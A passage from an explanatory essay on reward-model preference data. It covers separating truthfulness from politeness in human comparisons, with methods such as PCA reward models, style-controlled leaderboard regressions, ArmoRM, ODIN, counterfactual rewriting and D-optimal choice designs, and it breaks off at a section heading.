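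The second limit, which is more serious for measuring truthfulness, is that text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly for this reason. An embedding may encode that one answer names Canberra and the other Sydney, but not which is the capital of Australia. The method could therefore fail to find a truthfulness feature even in a dataset with many false answers. Developers can use it to learn a lot about whether tone varies, but to measure variation in truthfulness they still need someone to check the facts.

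### Why principal components are not qualities

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from embedding differences. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. This is the eigenvector calculation from the audit, applied to embeddings instead of scores. Luo and colleagues ran it on 550,000 pairs and used each component as a separate reward model, which scores answers by their position along that direction. They call these Decomposed Reward Models.

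The method adapts to a new user by using a few of their comparisons to weight the top 100 principal components. Luo and colleagues tested this on pairs that differ in qualities such as user-friendliness, scientific rigour and humour. With five comparisons per quality and a small base model, average accuracy was 90%, compared with 71% for a single reward model. Random directions weighted in the same way reached 85%, so most of the gain came from reweighting many directions, and less from using the principal components.

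The components need not correspond to qualities that anyone would name, such as truthfulness or politeness. In the business-plan dataset, they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which mean "better in both" and "more truthful but less polite". Any positive correlation gives these same two components if the two qualities vary equally. If the qualities are uncorrelated and vary equally, every direction has the same spread, so the choice of components is arbitrary. The components are truthfulness and politeness themselves only if the two qualities are uncorrelated and vary by different amounts, and in that case the developer has no confounding to worry about.

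The published results fit this. For the small base model, the same component did best on both user-friendliness and humour. Luo and colleagues say they did not investigate what each component stood for. When Movva and colleagues replaced their autoencoder with principal components, they found reliable descriptions for an average of 4.9 of 32 components, compared with 19.6 of the autoencoder's features.

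The raters' choices also have little influence on the components. Luo and colleagues subtract the rejected answer from the chosen one to get a difference d, but swapping the two only changes d to −d, which leaves d dᵀ the same. The choices affect only the step that centres the data, so the components mainly describe how the paired answers differ. In Movva and colleagues' terms, they describe what is measurable, and the weights have to come from the user's own comparisons.

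### A low conflict score can hide confounding

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, propose a measure of how much the qualities in a dataset compete, called Alignment Dimension Conflict. They train a reward model on the whole dataset and record its accuracy on each quality. Then they train a copy further on the comparisons for one quality and record how far its accuracy on the others falls. They repeat this for every quality, ignore any gains, and average the squares of the falls. The result was 85.0 for HH-RLHF and 67.2 for UltraFeedback.

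The researchers also built Hummer, a dataset designed to have a low conflict score. GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's answers on six qualities, including accuracy, tone and empathy, and the researchers grouped each pair by the quality on which its answers differed most. Hummer's conflict score was between 9.6 and 14.4, depending on how they filtered the pairs and trained the model.

A low conflict score is useful to a developer who wants to improve one quality without harming another, but it doesn't show that the data can separate the two. If truthfulness and politeness always rise together, training on either should improve accuracy on both, so fully confounded data could score zero.

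Sorting pairs by their largest difference doesn't remove confounding either. A pair whose answers differ by 3 in truthfulness and 2 in politeness would go into the truthfulness group, and a pair with the reverse differences would go into the politeness group, but in both pairs the more truthful answer is also more polite. A developer who treated the first group as evidence about truthfulness alone would attribute some of the effect of politeness to truthfulness.

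### Overruling the raters

Once an audit has found a problem, the simplest correction is to change the choices. On LMArena, visitors often preferred a chatbot that complied with a toxic request to one that refused. Movva and colleagues reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). Accuracy on the other questions did not change significantly.

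Reversing raters' choices afterwards works if the developer already knows which answer should win. A developer could reverse every choice of a polite falsehood over a blunt truth, but the resulting trade-off between truthfulness and politeness would be the developer's own and no longer evidence of what raters value.

### Holding style fixed with a regression

LMArena's leaderboard ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. In 2024 the organisation behind it noticed that GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed once the team controlled for length and for Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. In its simplest form, a control of this kind adds a term to the model:

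P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ·Δstyle)

Each chatbot has an overall strength s, and γ is the effect of style. The regression can estimate γ separately from the strengths because the difference in style between two chatbots varies from one meeting to the next. If one chatbot's answers were always longer than the other's by the same amount, we could not tell from their meetings alone whether it won because of length or content.

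LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the control to tone by adding the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. LMArena cautions that the analysis is observational and that positive sentiment may be correlated with answer quality.

That correlation could make the correction unfair. Suppose visitors care only about truthfulness, with a weight of 2, and that differences in truthfulness and warmth have a correlation of 0.5 across comparisons of the same chatbots. The regression has no truthfulness scores, so when choices are close it gives warmth a weight of about 1. The correction would then take a point from a chatbot for every unit of extra average warmth, even though warmth didn't affect how visitors voted.

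If the developer has scores for both truthfulness and politeness, regression works well because it estimates a weight for each instead of removing one. Correlation between the two still widens the margins of error on these weights, multiplying them by the square root of the variance inflation factor.

### Making a score uncorrelated with a cue

Other methods correct the reward model itself. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, predicts separate scores for 19 qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network reads the prompt and decides how much each score should count. Most of the scores turned out to be strongly correlated with verbosity, so ArmoRM adjusts each one:

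new score = old score − λ × verbosity score

For each quality, the researchers choose λ so that the new score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the verbosity adjustment contributed.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds the correction into training. Its reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and is trained so that their sum predicts raters' choices. Extra penalties push the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and push the quality output not to correlate with it. Another penalty pushes the two outputs to rely on different directions in the model's internal representation. The developer discards the length output before reinforcement learning.

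| Measure | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality output |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and length | 0.451 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy on all test pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN removed nearly all the correlation with little loss of accuracy. In a study with eight students, participants also preferred chatbots trained with ODIN to chatbots that gave answers of similar length but were trained with a simple length penalty. But the quality output was still right on fewer than half the pairs in which raters had chosen the shorter answer. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so the accuracies in the table imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher about 73% of the time, against 78% for the ordinary model. This is probably because ODIN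 penalises correlation across answers to many prompts, while a choice depends on the difference between two answers to the same prompt.

### Why erasing politeness goes too far

Using these methods on politeness instead of length would give politeness the wrong weight. Suppose half the answers are true, half are polite, and the two traits have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose also that raters give truthfulness a weight of 2 and politeness a weight of 1. A weighted sum that keeps the 2 for truthfulness is uncorrelated with politeness only if its weight on politeness is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, instead of the raters' 1.

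| Answer | Share of answers | Score with weights (2, 1) | Score uncorrelated with politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite truth | 40% | 3 | 0.8 |
| Blunt truth | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Polite falsehood | 10% | 1 | −1.2 |
| Rude falsehood | 40% | 0 | 0 |

After the correction, polite and impolite answers have the same average score, 0.4, as intended. But the correction now ranks impolite answers above polite ones when both are true, and also when both are false. This happens because polite answers are more often true, so the correction can equalise the averages only by penalising politeness itself.

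The same thing can happen with length, which should get no weight. If longer answers tend to contain more useful information, a score that rewards that information can be uncorrelated with length only if it penalises length. Giving a cue zero weight makes the score uncorrelated with it only when the cue is unrelated to everything else that matters.

The subtraction also removes much of what the developer wants to keep. After an adjustment like ArmoRM's, the truthfulness score keeps 1 − ρ² of its variation, where ρ is its correlation with the subtracted score. It keeps 64% at a correlation of 0.6, 19% at 0.9 and nothing at 1. Errors in the truthfulness score don't shrink in the same way, so at high correlations the adjusted score can consist mostly of errors.

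### Letting the model decide what to ignore

ArmoRM and ODIN both need the developer to name and measure the cue, which is easy for length and harder for politeness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which is meant to work without a named cue. CausalRM splits the model's internal representation of an answer into "causal" and "non-causal" parts and computes the reward from the causal part alone.

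Three training objectives guide how the representation is split into causal and non-causal parts. The causal part has to predict raters' choices while carrying as little information as possible. The two parts together have to be enough to reconstruct the original representation, so that the split doesn't discard information. A separate network is trained to predict the choices from the non-causal part, and the representation is trained to make those predictions inaccurate.

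On dialogue from the same source as the training data, CausalRM was 72.3% accurate, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. On four other dialogue datasets, their average accuracies were 62.3% and 59.7%. Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, then tested the models on pairs where the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's fell by 1.7.

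It isn't clear why CausalRM did so well. The phrase predicted the choices in the training data, and the training procedure removes anything that predicts choices from the non-causal part, so the phrase should have ended up in the part that determines the reward. The data did allow CausalRM to do well, because the phrase alone could not predict every choice. If the phrase was added independently to each answer, both answers or neither had it in 32% of pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in another 4%. If every chosen answer and no rejected answer had contained the phrase, a reward model could have predicted every choice from the phrase alone.

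Politeness is different because it really does influence raters. CausalRM should therefore keep it in the causal part with truthfulness, where both would contribute to a single score. In fully confounded data, any division of the credit between them would predict the choices equally well. A causal representation doesn't resolve this, so the developer would need new pairs, such as answers rewritten to change the tone but keep the facts.

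## Writing pairs of answers that separate the qualities

When existing comparisons don't separate truthfulness from politeness, a developer can produce answers that do, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend. Chatbots seldom insult their users, so they may hardly ever write blunt truths or rude falsehoods unless the developer asks for them.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose the business plan is to sell meal boxes for £10 each, and each box costs £12 to make and deliver. Each of the four answers below has an opening that sets the tone and a sentence that makes the claim.

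| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | "Thanks for sharing your plan. At this price you would lose £2 on every box." | "Thanks for sharing your plan. At this price you would make £2 on every box." |
| Rude | "A child could do this sum. At this price you would lose £2 on every box." | "A child could do this sum. At this price you would make £2 on every box." |

The true and false versions differ by one word, and the polite and rude versions differ only in their openings, which are about the same length. The polite opening thanks the user but doesn't praise the plan. "You've written a sound plan" would also be polite, but it is false, so it would make the polite, true version less truthful.

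The two polite answers differ only in truthfulness, so they are a one-quality pair with difference vector (1, 0). A rater with weights (2, 1) picks the true one 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the truthfulness weight is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The two true answers are a one-quality pair for politeness. The rater picks the polite one 73% of the time, which gives a politeness weight of about 1, so the exchange rate between the two qualities is 2. With 500 comparisons of each kind, the 95% margin on w_t − w_p would be about ±0.34. The earlier dataset also had 1,000 comparisons, 950 of polite truths against rude falsehoods and 50 of opposed pairs, but its margin was ±0.63.

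The rude truth and the polite falsehood are an opposed pair. If raters pick the truth more than half the time, the exchange rate is above 1. That conclusion holds under most kinds of noise, whereas the estimate from one-quality pairs relies on the Bradley–Terry rule to convert choice rates of 88% and 73% into weights of 2 and 1.

A developer can find the exchange rate between truthfulness and politeness by varying the size of the falsehood. "At this price you would break even" is halfway between losing £2 and making £2, so we might score its truthfulness as 0.5. With a polite opening, it scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2 for this rater, the same as the rude truth, so the rater picks each answer half the time. Half a unit of truthfulness is therefore worth one unit of politeness. The developer only has to find the point where the rater picks both answers equally often, but this method requires a scale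 for truthfulness, and a rater might not agree that breaking even is half true when the business would lose money.

The developer can also use the four answers to test the weighted sum. Weights of 2 and 1 predict that the rude truth beats the polite falsehood 73% of the time. If it actually wins 95% of the time, something is wrong with the model. The two false answers provide another test. A rater who thinks a polite lie is worse than a rude one would pick the polite answer from the true pair and the rude answer from the false pair, which no weighted sum allows. The developer could then add a term to the score:

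r = w_t·t + w_p·p + w_tp·t·p

Four answers have three independent score gaps, which is enough to estimate all three weights.

### Rewriting an answer twice

A developer needs answers like these to thousands of questions, so a language model usually has to write them. The obvious method is to ask the model to change only the tone of an existing answer, but models tend to change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever change it is asked to make. If the rude originals are full of typos and the polite rewrites have none, raters may prefer the rewrites for their spelling.

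Reber and colleagues solve this by having the model rewrite the answer twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back. The researcher compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the effect of spelling cancels out.

Researchers designed the method to measure what a reward model responds to, and tested it on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on the score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6 originally, −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after GPT-4o restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, 0. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as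 the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from one rewrite moved away from zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o fixed typos only when making a review more positive, the effects of those fixes would not cancel. Second, the side effects must add to the score separately from the attribute, so that a typo lowers the score by the same amount in a polite answer as in a rude one.

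Even when the side effects cancel, the pair may not be the one the developer wanted. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-4o had to change only how a review began, and it turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite kept the "ex". Both versions are now inaccurate, though the shared error doesn't bias the comparison. A similar error could make both the polite and the blunt answer false when the developer wanted both to be true, and people may value politeness differently in false answers.

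### What people chose when one feature changed

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers by double rewriting to study five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which they define as excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote the answers to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote them again to remove it. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

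People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Three language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. So models can't simply replace human raters in measuring how much people value a pleasant tone.

The 50% result doesn't establish that people give flattery a weight of zero, because the margin of error with 100 pairs is about ten percentage points, and because half the raters may like flattery while half dislike it. The sycophantic rewrites also agreed with users' opinions, for instance that modern art is lazy, so some may have changed the answer's claims as well as its warmth.

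Majority votes also exaggerate weights. If each of three raters independently prefers the polite answer 73% of the time, the majority prefers it 82% of the time, which would imply a weight of 1.5 instead of 1. A developer estimating weights should therefore keep the individual votes.

People chose answers with jargon less often in the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, than in ordinary data. In a sample of 2,500 ordinary comparisons from a widely used training set, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. One explanation is that jargon in ordinary data tends to come with other things people like, such as detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may also notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

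### Training on pairs with labels assigned by rule

Most work on rewritten pairs aims instead for a reward model that ignores superficial features, and the researchers themselves decide which answer in each new pair should win.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a method called CROME. It divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, which determine how good the answer is, and spurious ones, which merely go along with quality in the data. The method works as follows:

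1. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash names five causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of those attributes. The better version always wins.
3. To make ties, it attaches two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so they should score the same.
4. An ordinary reward model judges the new pairs, and the researchers keep those where it is wrong or unsure.

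The original data were about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, and the final training set was about 3.5 times as large. For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the score gap. This loss is lowest when the gap is zero.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, made new pairs by shuffling the answers in a dataset of 700,000 comparisons, without rewriting any. Each prompt also received answers written for other prompts. An answer written for the prompt beats one written for another, and two answers written for other prompts tie. If the original winners were often long, the new pairs include many long losers, so length predicts the winner less well. After filtering, they had 2.4 million training examples.

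Srivastava and colleagues compared the two methods with an ordinary reward model, training all three on UltraFeedback. These are the results for Bradley–Terry models built on Gemma-2-9B. The last column gives results on reWordBench, which paraphrases or reformats the questions and answers of RewardBench, mostly without changing their meaning.

| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
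|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| CROME | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

CROME did slightly worse than the other two on pairs like its training data and better on both other tests. Its biggest gain on RewardBench was in safety, where it scored 84.1% and RRM scored 73.1%. It scored lower than RRM on a set of difficult chat questions, 65.8% to 69.2%.

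The RRM method also improved the chatbots that Liu and colleagues trained with it. On a benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's and adjusts for length, the win rate rose from 33% to 52%, and the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used their five features for training. They looked for comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. Training on these pairs reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the new pairs pushed them further in that direction.

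More recent methods mostly change how the pairs are made. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) built pairs to separate content quality from length. *DynaCF* (2026) replaces free-form rewriting with fixed substitution rules. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest which behaviours a reward model favours. They checked each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If a behaviour seemed unrelated to quality, they added it to losing answers and retrained the reward model, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

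With one reward model, this raised accuracy on a test of resistance to superficial cues from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain may have come from having more data.

### Why rule-made labels can't reveal the exchange rate

All these methods require someone to know in advance which attributes should count. That is a reasonable requirement for padding or a stray opening phrase, but people may want politeness. Srivastava and colleagues list it as a spurious attribute, along with length and formatting. A reward model studied by He and colleagues preferred friendly, validating replies, a preference they describe as less closely related to substantive quality. Liu and colleagues class anything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact, which would include much of politeness.

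Suppose the human comparisons contain only polite truths against rude falsehoods, and the polite truth wins 95% of the time. The weights on truthfulness and politeness must then add up to 3, but any split between them fits the data. Suppose we add comparisons where a polite answer and a rude one both address the wrong question and raters call them a tie, and that truthfulness doesn't matter in an irrelevant answer. In a reward model that uses a weighted sum, these ties force the weight on politeness to zero, so the weights become (3, 0). The model would learn the same weights if the raters' real weights were (2, 1), (1, 2) or (0, 3).

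Liu and colleagues' own example of the problem is a genuine signal and an artifact that are perfectly correlated, and their extra pairs resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the artifact shouldn't count. For politeness, the tie label itself is doubtful. Someone who asks how to repot a cactus and gets an answer about meal boxes would probably still prefer the version without the insult. (A flexible reward model could also learn that politeness counts only in relevant answers, and then the ties would not settle its weight there.)

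Rule-made labels can also override information from real choices. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of three kinds of pair:

- one-quality pairs for truthfulness, with human choices
- one-quality pairs for politeness, with human choices
- opposed pairs in which, by rule, the truth always wins

A developer would get the third kind of pair by adding politeness to the false answer, as Bharadwaj and colleagues added features to losing answers. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs gives the following results.

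| Raters' real weights | Real exchange rate | Learned weights | Learned exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (3.1, 0.6) | 4.9 |
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | (2.3, 0.8) | 2.8 |

The raters in the second row prefer the polite falsehood to the blunt truth, but the reward model learns the opposite.

Pairs that differ in only one quality and are labeled by a rule have a similar problem. If the more truthful answer always wins, the data show that truthfulness has a positive weight but put no upper limit on it. The size of the learned weight then depends on the other data and on details such as how long training lasts.

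A developer who has decided that truth should always take priority over politeness can enforce that decision with labels of this kind. To find out what people want, the developer has to show them pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other is more polite, and record which they choose.

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) comes fairly close to such an experiment. Researchers asked 156 people to respond to scenarios in which someone's performance had earned between zero and three hearts. The goal was to be informative, to be kind, or both, and some scenarios gave no goal. Another 156 people then chose between responses that did and didn't fit the goal, and between responses that did and didn't match the rating. These choices show which responses suit a given goal, so they don't measure how much people value informativeness relative to kindness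 in general. But the same materials would make good opposed pairs if evaluators compared an informative response with a kind one to the same poor performance and were free to prefer either.

### When softer also means vaguer

The exchange rate will still be wrong if the pairs don't differ the way the developer thinks they do. Suppose the developer asks a language model to make a rude but truthful answer polite, and it replaces "you would lose £2 on every box" with "the margins could be a little tight". The new answer is gentler, but it also tells the user less.

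Suppose this vagueness lowers truthfulness by 0.3 units. The developer records the difference vector as (0, 1), but it is actually (−0.3, 1). For a rater with weights (2, 1), the gap is 0.4 instead of 1, so the rater picks the polite answer 60% of the time instead of 73%. The developer concludes that politeness has a weight of 0.4. If the estimated weight on truthfulness is correct, the estimated exchange rate is 5 instead of 2.

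Among false answers, the error goes the other way, because softening makes the answer more truthful. "The margins could be quite healthy" is less false than "you would make £2 on every box". If the gain in truthfulness is also 0.3, the gap is 1.6, and so is the apparent weight on politeness. The two errors cancel if the developer averages over equal numbers of true and false pairs. But someone who looked at the two kinds of pair separately would think raters value politeness four times as much in falsehoods as in truths.

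Rewriting twice solves this only in some cases. If the original is rude and precise, the first rewrite is polite and vague. The second is rude again but still leaves out the £2, so both rewrites are vague and they differ only in tone. If the original is polite and precise, the first rewrite is rude and precise and the second is polite and vague, so they differ in vagueness as well as tone. The side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite, which breaks Reber and colleagues' first assumption. Starting from rude originals would help, unless the rewriter also makes rude answers sound more certain.

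Style edits can add claims as well as remove them. He and colleagues give an example in which an answer predicts an accuracy of about 70%. To make it sound more credible, the rewriter added that it had "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate. They present this as a superficial change, but the confidence level is a new claim that could be wrong.

### Checking the rewrites

Developers can reduce these errors with stricter instructions. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to study language models as judges, instructs the rewriter to "keep every fact, number, name and claim" when shortening a review. He et al. first have a language model find the passages that show the behaviour, then tell the rewriter to edit those passages and as little else as possible. Two models, one of which had also done the rewriting, rated the results from 1 to 10 on 50 pairs. Compared with plain instructions,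 the procedure raised average scores for removing a behaviour from 8.0 to 9.3 with one judge and from 8.4 to 9.2 with the other. Adding a behaviour was easier, and plain instructions already scored about 9.4. The procedure also drops behaviours that don't clearly distinguish the two answers, so part of the gain may come from avoiding difficult cases.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) adds checks after the rewriting. A separate model judges each rewrite, and automatic tests check, for example, that the target feature has changed and that the text is 0.75 to 1.30 times its original length. The researchers discard rewrites that fail. In mathematics problems, where the feature is a sentence stating an opinion, they replace or delete the whole sentence, so nothing else changes. The meal-box answers work the same way, because the tone is confined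 to the opening.

These checks might not catch a correction that had become vaguer. To catch that, a developer could have someone list the claims in each answer in neutral words and compare the lists. "You would lose £2 on every box" and "the margins could be a little tight" would clearly not match. The person listing the claims wouldn't need to judge whether they are true, so tone couldn't influence that judgement.

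The rewrites don't have to be perfect if the developer measures how much each quality changed. In the example above, independent scores would give the real difference vector, (−0.3, 1). With w_t = 2 from the truthfulness pairs, the equation −0.3 × 2 + w_p = 0.4 gives the correct weight on politeness, 1.

Errors in the scores distort the exchange rate between truthfulness and politeness most when the two qualities are strongly correlated. A developer who writes the pairs can make the qualities nearly uncorrelated, so these errors would still matter, but less than in ordinary data. Combining rewriting with independent scoring therefore works better than using either alone.

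### Combinations that sound unnatural

The rude falsehood is an insult followed by good news, and raters may reject it partly because it sounds strange. The developer would count this as a preference for politeness. If the strangeness lowers the rude falsehood's score by half a point, raters choose the polite one over it 82% of the time instead of 73%, and the apparent weight on politeness is 1.5 instead of 1.

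*Thought Branches* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that edited text can have different effects from natural text. The researchers changed sentences in language models' written reasoning and let the models continue. Handwritten edits and sentences taken from elsewhere often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the models ignored them or quickly reversed course. When the researchers had the same model generate a new sentence at that point, the replacement fitted better and had a much larger effect. The models were reading their own reasoning, so human raters may react differently to an edited answer.

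For chatbot answers, a similar approach would be to ask for many complete answers, some blunt and some courteous, and pair those that make the same claims. These should sound more natural than edited answers. However, Reber and colleagues warn that answers written separately, even to instructions such as "respond in a kind way", may differ in much more than the intended attribute, so independent scores are even more important here. People can also write the answers, which costs more but may produce more believable rudeness.

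It is harder to get raters to pay attention to each quality as they normally would. If Bharadwaj and colleagues are right that people notice a feature more when it is isolated, one-quality pairs could exaggerate both weights. The ratio between the weights would still be correct if both were exaggerated by the same factor. The developer can check for exaggeration with opposed pairs, where raters see both differences at once. If one-quality pairs give weights of 4 for truthfulness and 2 for politeness, they predict that raters will prefer the blunt truth to the polite falsehood 88% of the time. If raters prefer it only 73% of the time, those weights are too large.

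### Politeness that depends on what the answer says

A writer can add polite wording, such as a greeting or an apology, without changing any claim. But politeness can also mean saying less. When someone asks whether they could have prevented a pet's death, a kind answer may leave out details that a candid one would include, and no rewrite can both include those details and spare the person from hearing them.

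Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Changing a causal attribute often changes spurious ones too (a clearer answer may also be longer), and changing a spurious attribute can affect a causal one. They say this is why CROME makes its ties by swapping the question instead of rewriting the style. This doesn't help here, because the weight on politeness has to come from answers that are relevant to the question.

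If the developer varies politeness only in the opening sentences, the comparisons measure only how much raters value polite openings. A rater might care little about being thanked but a great deal about how much bad news an answer contains. The developer would then overestimate how much this rater values truthfulness relative to politeness, and train a chatbot that is more candid than the rater wants.

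Discarding failed rewrites makes this worse. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* lets its editor declare an edit infeasible, which is sensible when the goal is to remove a shortcut. In a study of truthfulness and politeness, though, the infeasible cases would mostly be those where the two conflict, such as the question about the pet. The developer would then learn the exchange rate only for questions where it matters least. When the two qualities conflict, the developer can instead show raters the candid answer and the gentle one as an opposed pair, with independent scores for how much each one tells the user and how kindly.

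## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A developer who can produce all four kinds of answer must still choose which pairs to show raters, because every judgement costs money. Statisticians have studied such choices for about a century, and market researchers routinely use their methods.

### Designed choices in market research

A factorial design tests every combination of the factors. With two qualities at two levels each, these are the four answers about the business plan. The number doubles with each extra quality, so ten qualities would need 1,024 kinds of answer. Researchers often use a fractional factorial design instead, which is a subset of the combinations chosen so that the qualities remain uncorrelated.

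Suppose the developer adds brevity to truthfulness and politeness. Four of the eight combinations are enough to estimate all three weights:

- a brief polite truth
- a long blunt truth
- a long polite falsehood
- a brief rude falsehood

The drawback of this saving is that brevity is fully confounded with any interaction between truthfulness and politeness, because an answer is brief exactly when it is either both true and polite or neither. Raters who think a polite lie is worse than a rude one would appear to like short answers.

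Conjoint analysis, which market researchers have used since the 1970s, applies such designs to products. Phones with a long battery life tend to cost more, so sales records confound battery life with price. The researcher instead describes imaginary phones in which the two vary separately, and asks people which they would buy. If the fitted weights are 1.2 for an extra day of battery life and 0.8 for a price cut of £100, an extra day is worth £150. The weights for truthfulness and politeness give an exchange rate in the same way.

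Most of the statistics used in conjoint analysis carries over to text. The usual model for choices between two products is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of the products' attributes. Market researchers also avoid pairs in which one product is better in every way, since nearly everyone makes the same choice. The same advice applies to pairing a polite truth with a rude falsehood.

This control over attributes is lost when raters compare chatbot answers. Respondents accept a product card's statement that the battery lasts two days, but raters have to work out for themselves how truthful an answer is. A writer also can't always change an answer's tone without changing its content. A developer could imitate the cards by showing raters descriptions, such as "courteous, with one factual error", instead of answers. But a reward model has to score real texts, in which raters may not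 notice the error.

### D-optimal design

Suppose the developer can ask for 100 comparisons and the raters' weights are (2, 1). For any proposed set of pairs, the developer can calculate the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much they would learn about the weights from the raters' choices. To rank the sets, the developer has to reduce each matrix to a single number. D-optimal design uses the determinant and picks the set with the largest one.

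With enough data, the plausible values of the two weights fill an ellipse whose area is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so a larger determinant means less joint uncertainty about the weights. Measuring politeness in different units multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor. The choice of units therefore doesn't affect which design has the largest determinant, although it did matter for the ridge penalty.

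| Pairs (difference vectors) | Rows of the information matrix | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of (1, 1) | (4.52, 4.52), (4.52, 4.52) | 0 |
| 50 of (1, 0) and 50 of (0, 1) | (5.25, 0), (0, 9.83) | 52 |
| 50 of (1, 1) and 50 of (1, −1) | (12.09, −7.57), (−7.57, 12.09) | 89 |
| 50 of (0, 1) and 50 of (1, −1) | (9.83, −9.83), (−9.83, 19.66) | 97 |

The designs that score 52 and 97 both include 50 one-quality pairs for politeness. The other 50 pairs differ only in truthfulness in the first design, and set a blunt truth against a polite falsehood in the second. The rater picks the true answer 88% of the time in the truthfulness pairs, where P(1 − P) is 0.105, and 73% of the time in the opposed pairs, where it is 0.197. Choices in the opposed pairs are nearer to even odds, so each one gives the developer nearly twice as much information. For two weights, the determinant grows with the square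 of the number of comparisons, so the one-quality design would need about 137 comparisons to reach 97.

How informative a pair is depends on how its answers differ as well as on how evenly it splits raters. Two identical answers would split raters equally, but their difference vector is (0, 0), so they add nothing to the matrix. The direction of the difference also matters, which is why pairs of (1, 1) are useful in the third design despite their predictable outcomes. The best possible mix of these four kinds of pair has 47 opposed pairs, 35 one-quality pairs for politeness and 18 pairs of polite truths with rude falsehoods. Its determinant is 99, so the simpler design that scores 97 is nearly as good.

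A developer who cares only about the exchange rate has a stronger reason to use opposed pairs. In large samples, 50 politeness pairs and 50 opposed pairs estimate the exchange rate more precisely than any other mix of these four kinds. The design with only one-quality pairs measures the truthfulness weight slightly better, but it would need about three times as many comparisons to estimate the exchange rate as precisely. With opposed pairs, the errors in the two weights tend to go in the same direction, so they partly cancel in the ratio.

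### Designing without knowing the weights

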